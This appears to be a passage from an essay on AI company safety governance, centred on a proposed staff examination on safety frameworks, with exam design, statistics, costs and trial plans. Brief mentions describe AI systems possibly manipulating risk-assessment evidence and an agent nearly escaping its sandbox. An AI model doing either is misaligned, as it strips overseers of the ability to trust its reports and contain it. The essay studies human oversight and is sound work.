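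Both companies are also trying to limit the effects of human mistakes. OpenAI is working on tools that would stop an evaluation if the people paged don't respond. Anthropic is building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weak safeguards. These measures resemble the email warnings in the phishing trials, which worked better than training. But people still have to decide which alarms are serious, and a badly set up control can create false confidence, as the supposedly sealed test environment did.

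Either company might have trained its staff without announcing it, but these publications show that neither considered training important enough to mention in its public account.

### What outsiders concluded

People outside the companies haven't concluded that staff need an examination either. In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue that the public knows about the incidents only because the companies chose to reveal them. They therefore support the FRONTIER Act and its independent verification organisations. Freedman runs an organisation that promotes such verification, so he has an interest in the answer. But the fourth Anthropic incident supports the argument, since Anthropic found it while gathering records to share with METR for an outside review, which led the company to look at files it had missed.

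David Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, helped draft its Preparedness Framework, and resigned after the breach. In an essay in *The Atlantic*, he wrote that people need to look "deeper than specific rules or new laws" and talk about culture, according to People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*. He thinks the company moves too quickly from one launch to the next to take enough care.

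Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* reports that Robinson wants AI companies to learn from experts in nuclear engineering and aviation. Both industries test their operators, but he emphasises their redundancy, which keeps one person's mistake from causing a disaster. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Robinson is one former employee, and colleagues who stayed may see the company differently. But he helped write the framework, and he doesn't think the company's problem was a lack of knowledge about it.

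### Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause

In its first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if it couldn't put the necessary safety measures in place in time. The company removed that promise in February 2026. Under the new version, it would consider a delay if it believed that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant, but it could carry on if a competitor was level or ahead.

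Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained this change to *Time* magazine. He had earlier served as the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, so ignorance of the policy can't account for the change. He said that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models, and that promises by one company made little sense when its competitors were racing ahead.

Anthropic gave several other reasons. If careful companies stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose influence and the ability to study the most advanced models. Governments had also done less than Anthropic had hoped in 2023. Some of the security measures it had planned for later models were probably beyond any single company. The tests were also less conclusive than it had expected, so it could be hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold.

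These arguments are serious, since a pause by one company might do little for safety if a rival released an equally dangerous model a month later. But all except the last were easy to foresee in 2023, when Anthropic already had competitors and regulation was not guaranteed. The promise was valuable because it was supposed to hold even when it became hard to keep.

Critics, including thezvi, concentrated on this point. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, who had read an early draft, told *Time* that Anthropic seemed to be moving into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk weren't keeping up with the models. He also worried that, without firm thresholds, danger could grow gradually without setting off an alarm. But he approved of the greater openness in the new version, which requires Anthropic to publish regular risk reports and a list of safety goals.

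Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. Anthropic says many of them require coordination across the company. Employees might need to know the goals to do their part, so an examination could be of some use. But Anthropic can miss a goal more easily than it can break a promise, and an examiner could only ask employees what Anthropic hopes to do.

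The leaders' expertise probably made the change easier, because they knew which commitments would soon become hard to keep. An employee who had passed an exam on the policy in January would have had to learn a new answer to its most important question.

The revision doesn't prove that Anthropic became less careful. In April it froze changes to its practice tasks. Over the summer it temporarily stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models and paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks. It made these pauses without the old pledge, though they were much narrower than the one it had promised in 2023, and most of its other work continued. In the August post, Anthropic also says the world would benefit if the whole industry adopted a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate its pace as soon as possible. That would remove the competitive disadvantage Anthropic had given as a reason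 for dropping the pledge.

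## What an examination on AI safety documents could measure

The missile officers and auditors who cheated had strong reasons to want high marks and could easily get the answers. A frontier AI company could avoid both problems by supervising the examination and keeping the marks out of promotion decisions. It would still have to decide what a pass should show, because it would need different questions to test whether people know the safety framework, can apply it and are willing to delay a model launch.

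### A design for a company of 5,000

Suppose a frontier company has 5,000 employees. About 600 of them train models, test them for dangerous capabilities, monitor their behaviour or respond to alarms. Another 25, including the chief executive, approve risk reports and launches or can overrule the people who do. These 625 would sit the full examination under supervision, answering 40 multiple-choice questions and then working through a timed scenario. The other 4,375 would get a short lesson and ten questions on how to report a concern, with no penalty for a low score.

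An outside body would write and mark the examination. Most people who understand the framework well enough to write questions about it would also have to sit the examination, so the company's specialists would check the facts in a large bank of questions without knowing which ones would be used. Everyone would take the full examination once a year, with short quizzes in between to help them remember the framework and an extra quiz after each change to it.

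An engineer who failed would keep her job and salary. She would lose certain permissions, such as those to dismiss an alarm or sign off a test result, and a colleague who had passed would have to countersign for her. She could retake the examination once that year. If she failed again, the company would move her to work that didn't need those permissions.

A chief executive who failed would keep running the business but couldn't approve a risk report or a launch. The board would give that power to someone who had passed. This would be awkward to arrange at Anthropic, because under its policy the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes. Unless a regulator imposed the rule, the chief executive would have to propose it himself, knowing it could take away his authority.

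### Three questions from one rule

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* contains a short rule that is well suited to an exam question. A model that reaches the High threshold needs safeguards before release, and a model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development, "irrespective of deployment plans".

A recall question could be: "A model still in development reaches Critical. When does the rule require safeguards?"

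- (a) Before release, and no earlier
- (b) During development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model
- (c) During development, but only if OpenAI plans to release the model
- (d) Only after a second test confirms the result

The answer is (b), and anyone who has read the rule recently should get it right.

An application question gives the candidate a case she hasn't seen: "A model has reached High but not Critical, and its safeguards aren't ready. One team wants to release it on Monday, and another wants to keep training it. Which of these does the rule forbid?" The options are the release, the training, both and neither. The correct answer is the release alone. A candidate who remembers only that dangerous models need safeguards will probably choose "both". The question must be limited to this rule, because a separate security rule might restrict the training, so a well-informed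 candidate could defend a different answer.

The timed scenario starts at four o'clock on a Friday, and the company will launch a model on Monday morning. The candidate has 20 minutes, the framework, a working message system and a folder of documents. The folder includes last week's approval, which relies on a test in which the model failed to break into a well-defended network. A log shows that the test stopped halfway through. A colleague has since rerun part of it, and the model got in twice. The product director writes that customers are waiting and that two successes could be luck.

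The candidate earns marks for noticing that the approval relies on an incomplete test and for telling the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews OpenAI's safeguards, before Monday. She also earns marks for asking to delay the launch and for asking whether the development work is safe to continue if the model turns out to be at Critical. She loses a mark if she says the model has definitely reached the threshold, since two successes don't establish that. Real warnings can be just as incomplete. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the evidence on Astra as preliminary.

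The chief executive would get a later part of the same story, in which the advisory group recommends a delay and a competitor is launching on Tuesday. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group's guidance goes to the company's leadership for a final decision, so she is allowed to reject it and the examiner can't fail her just for doing so. But he can check whether she knows which risk the group is worried about, has an answer to its evidence, and can say what result would change her mind.

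### Reliability and validity

Specialists in testing call an examination reliable if the same person would get a similar result on another day, with other questions or from another examiner. They call it valid if the evidence supports the conclusion people draw from the score. A question about when a policy took effect could be very reliable, but the answers would give a company almost no evidence about who should handle an alarm.

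Multiple-choice tests are usually reliable because they contain many questions and a computer marks them. A common measure of reliability is the correlation between scores on two equivalent versions of a test, from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (perfect agreement). The Spearman–Brown formula predicts that doubling the number of questions changes a reliability of r to 2r ÷ (1 + r), so a reliability of 0.75 would rise to about 0.86.

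Scenarios are harder to mark consistently. Suppose two examiners each pass 80% of candidates. They would agree on 68% of candidates even if they decided at random (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so an agreement rate of 75% would be poor. Examiners need a detailed list of actions to look for and practice marking the same recordings. Candidates also do well in one scenario and badly in another, as the phishing trial suggested, so a company shouldn't take away someone's permissions over a single exercise.

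The scenario is more likely to be valid because it resembles the job. But it could also measure how fast someone reads English, which matters at a company that recruits from all over the world. Giving candidates the background documents a day earlier would reduce this problem. Candidates also know that the launch isn't real, so an engineer who stops it has shown that she recognises the problem and knows whom to call, but not that she would defy a real director.

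The examiner can defend the content of the questions by analysing each job, as the NRC does, but can find out whether the scores predict conduct at work only by checking them against how people later behave there.

### How often a weak candidate would pass

The pass mark in this design is 80%, or 32 of the 40 questions, the same percentage the NRC uses. People chose both pass marks. The Bar Examiner's *Standard Setting 101*, written for people who run law examinations, explains that passing scores don't exist until some group develops them. In one common approach, the Angoff method, experts imagine a barely competent candidate and estimate her chance of answering each question correctly. The sum of those chances becomes the pass mark.

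Suppose an engineer knows 60% of the material and guesses the rest. With four options, her chance of getting any one question right is

0.6 + (0.4 × 0.25) = 0.7

She therefore averages 28 correct answers out of 40, or 70%, but needs 32 to pass. The chance of exactly k correct answers is C(40, k) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3⁴⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(40, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions from 40. Summing this for k from 32 to 40 gives 0.111, so she passes about 11% of the time.

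Her chance of failing all three independent sittings is 0.889³, or about 0.70, so she has about a 30% chance of passing at least one without learning anything. The table shows how this chance changes with the length of the test and the number of sittings.

| Questions | Needed to pass | One sitting | Up to two | Up to three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 24% | 42% | 56% |
| 40 | 32 | 11% | 21% | 30% |
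| 100 | 80 | 2% | 3% | 5% |

Most of her luck comes from which questions appear. If the paper always contained exactly 24 questions she knew, she would have to guess eight of the other 16 correctly, which she would do less than 3% of the time. An examiner can reduce this luck by fixing the number of questions on each topic, so that no candidate gets too many questions on her best topic.

The sittings also have to be independent. Her chances should rise if she studies between them, but not because she meets the same questions again. With a bank of 300 questions, two randomly chosen papers of 40 would have about five in common.

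Without retakes, some competent people would fail. An engineer who knows 80% of the material would score 85% on average, but she would fail a single 40-question test about 14% of the time and a single 100-question test about 7% of the time. The weak engineer would pass a 100-question test with one retake about 3% of the time, compared with 30% for a 40-question test with two retakes. The competent engineer would fail every sitting less than 1% of the time under either arrangement.

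Bertola (2024) analyses how retakes at universities affect the incentive to study. When students can retake an exam, better preparation raises their overall chance of passing steeply at first, then more slowly. With three attempts, a student who improves her chance at each sitting from 10% to 20% raises her overall chance by 22 percentage points. A student who goes from 50% to 60% gains only six points, compared with ten if she had a single attempt. Generous retakes might therefore persuade the least prepared engineers to do some reading, while the fairly well prepared decide that they have done enough.

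### The cost in staff time

Reading would take longer than any other part. If the company's framework and its main risk chapter were as long as Anthropic's, they would total about 75 pages, which would take nearly four hours to read at three minutes a page. The estimate below adds four hours for the quizzes, the examination and a discussion of the results. All the figures are assumptions.

| Activity | People | Hours each | Total hours |
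|---|---|---|---|
| Short lesson and ten questions | 4,375 | 1 | 4,375 |
| Full examination, technical staff | 600 | 8 | 4,800 |
| Full examination, people who approve or overrule | 25 | 12 | 300 |
| Retakes | 90 | 3 | 270 |
| Writing questions and scenarios | – | – | 1,000 |
| Marking scenarios, two examiners each | – | – | 940 |

The total is about 11,700 hours a year, equal to six or seven full-time jobs, or 0.13% of the company's working time. Giving all 5,000 employees the full version would take 40,000 hours, not counting writing or marking. A 100-question paper for the 625 would add roughly 900 hours. The company could spare the time for any of these, though the specialists checking the questions might otherwise be testing models.

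### Keeping up with new versions

An examiner who writes 300 good questions might find half of them out of date within months. Anthropic replaced version 3.0 of its policy after 37 days, and each of the next two versions after 27. Google DeepMind (2025) revised its framework that September and added a new kind of capability level the following April.

But most revisions are small. Version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy mainly gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust more say over outside reviews. If the examiner had recorded which clause each question depended on, she could have withdrawn the affected questions that day and kept the rest, but the February rewrite would have made most of the questions unusable.

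New questions also need a trial, because a question that strong candidates miss as often as weak ones is probably flawed. The examiner could include a few unscored questions in each paper and start scoring them once she had enough answers to judge them. With only 625 candidates a year this would be slow, so a company whose rules change every month would have to accept less well-tested questions.

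Writing the exam questions could also improve the documents. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic described its research threshold in words that could mean doubling either the rate of AI progress or researchers' productivity. Readers pointed this out after publication, and Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it meant the rate of progress. Someone trying to write a question with a single correct answer might have found the ambiguity before the policy was published.

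### Candidates who use AI

AI systems can already answer questions like the first two, and staff at an AI company have access to excellent systems. An audit partner at KPMG Australia uploaded training material to an AI tool to help answer an internal test about AI. City AM's *KPMG partner fined for using AI to cheat on internal training* reports that the firm fined the partner A$10,000 and required a retake. Outlook Business' *KPMG Australia Partner Fined $7,000 for Using AI to Cheat in Training* adds that the firm had caught 28 employees misusing AI in internal assessments that financial year.

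A supervised room without personal devices would prevent most of this. But an engineer could reasonably ask why she has to know something that Claude or ChatGPT could tell her in seconds. She would be free to ask them at work, so an examination that forbids it tests her under conditions she would rarely face there.

Someone who can ask an AI model still has to notice that there is something to ask about, which was the difficulty in the phishing trial. She also can't rely on the answer when the model might be the source of the danger. Anthropic warns in its policy that, at its research threshold, AI systems might do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and might be able to manipulate the evidence. A scenario could therefore let candidates use an AI assistant but give them an AI-written summary that leaves out the interrupted test. Candidates who opened the log would find the omission.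 This would measure whether people check a model's work, which seems more useful than measuring whether they can work without one.

### Questions on which experts disagree

An examiner would have trouble marking answers to the question of whether Anthropic's models had crossed the research threshold by July 2026. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators who thought this plausible also agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes much of the confidential evidence as open to several interpretations. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the same assessment and thought the threshold had already been crossed.

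Using the company's official position as the answer key wouldn't help, because the "right" answer would have changed when Anthropic declared the threshold met in November. Zinner also points out that the public doesn't have enough of the company's forecasts to judge that declaration, so an outside examiner couldn't check the conclusion she was marking candidates against.

An examiner can ask about the argument instead. For example, the policy compares the pace of progress with two baselines: the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. A candidate could explain why the policy uses both, or what evidence would persuade her that the threshold had been crossed. Her answers can be right or wrong regardless of what she thinks of Anthropic's decision.

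Understanding an argument is different from agreeing with it. An engineer who thinks talk of catastrophe is overblown should still get full marks for explaining that Anthropic worries about automated research because it could make other dangerous capabilities arrive very quickly. A colleague who shares the worry but thinks the threshold is about researchers' productivity should lose marks. The economist Bryan Caplan has suggested a demanding test of this kind, in which someone must state an opposing view so well that its supporters can't tell she rejects it. Examiners could borrow the idea by asking each candidate for the best case against her own decision in the scenario.

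That still leaves the examiner with a lot of influence, because staff will infer from her choice of topics which risks matter. A panel that included both sceptics and people who worry more than the company does could remove any question whose answer its members disputed. The company could also publish old exam papers so that others could check them for bias. But removing disputed questions would exclude some of the most important ones, including whether a particular model is too dangerous to build. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that ruling out its earlier research threshold required more subjective assessments than it would like.

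### What a pass rate hides

Suppose 120 of the 600 technical staff know only 60% of the material and the rest know nearly all of it. If the company allows three sittings and the 120 don't study in between, about 36 of them will pass. The company could move the roughly 84 who fail to different work and announce that everyone in a safety role had passed. About one in fourteen of the people in those roles would still not know 40% of the material.

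The announcement would also not show whether the company follows its framework. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that it had completed one round of tests three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. It judged the risk minimal. An audit can find such lapses, but a staff examination probably wouldn't, since the people involved may have known the rules well.

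Showing the board the results for each topic and the most common mistakes in the scenarios would reduce the false reassurance. If half the on-call engineers had told the product director about the problem but not the advisory group, the board would know what to fix. A regulator could also forbid companies from citing a pass rate as evidence that a model is safe. Outsiders may draw that conclusion anyway, and it is hard to see how any exam design could stop them.

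### A trial across teams

The company could introduce the examination gradually to find out whether it changes anything. It would divide the 600 technical staff into 24 teams of 25 and draw lots to decide when each team started. Nobody would take the examination in the first quarter, and six teams would start in each of the next four quarters. Statisticians call this a stepped-wedge trial. Every team eventually takes part, and most quarters have both examined and unexamined teams to compare, so a new model or a revised framework affects both groups at once.

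Test scores would be a poor outcome to measure, because people who have studied for a test do better on it. The company could count reported near misses, such as an agent that almost got out of its sandbox, but a rise might mean either that more were happening or that staff were reporting them more honestly. To separate the two, an outside team could plant a known number of harmless anomalies in logs and test results, as the hospital did with fake phishing emails, and measure how many of them staff reported and how quickly.

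Planting two anomalies per team each quarter would give the 15-month trial 240 anomalies, half of them in teams that had started the examination. If unexamined teams reported 50% of theirs, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to about 68%. It would often miss smaller improvements. In practice, the trial would be somewhat less sensitive than this, because members of a team behave alike and the comparison has to allow for changes over time. Engineers also talk to colleagues in other teams, which would make the examination look less effective than it was.

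Some of the benefit might come from reading the documents or from a reminder that the company cares about them. The company could therefore give half the teams the documents and a reminder one quarter before their examination. If those teams improved as much in that quarter as they did after the examination, the company could do without the examination.

Launches delayed for safety reasons are closer to the examination's purpose. Anthropic postponed the training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks in November 2026. According to Mathur, the reason was to meet a higher standard, not any incident. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers voiced safety concerns. But a company makes perhaps a few such decisions a year, too few for statistics, and each involves many teams.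 Outside reviewers could instead study each decision, including the launches that went ahead, and ask who raised a concern, what they knew and whether a delay was justified. The reviewers shouldn't know which teams had taken the examination or assume that more delays are better.

The trial can't cover the chief executive, since a company has only one. Instead, the reviewers could compare what she said she would do in her scenario with what she did at the next real launch.
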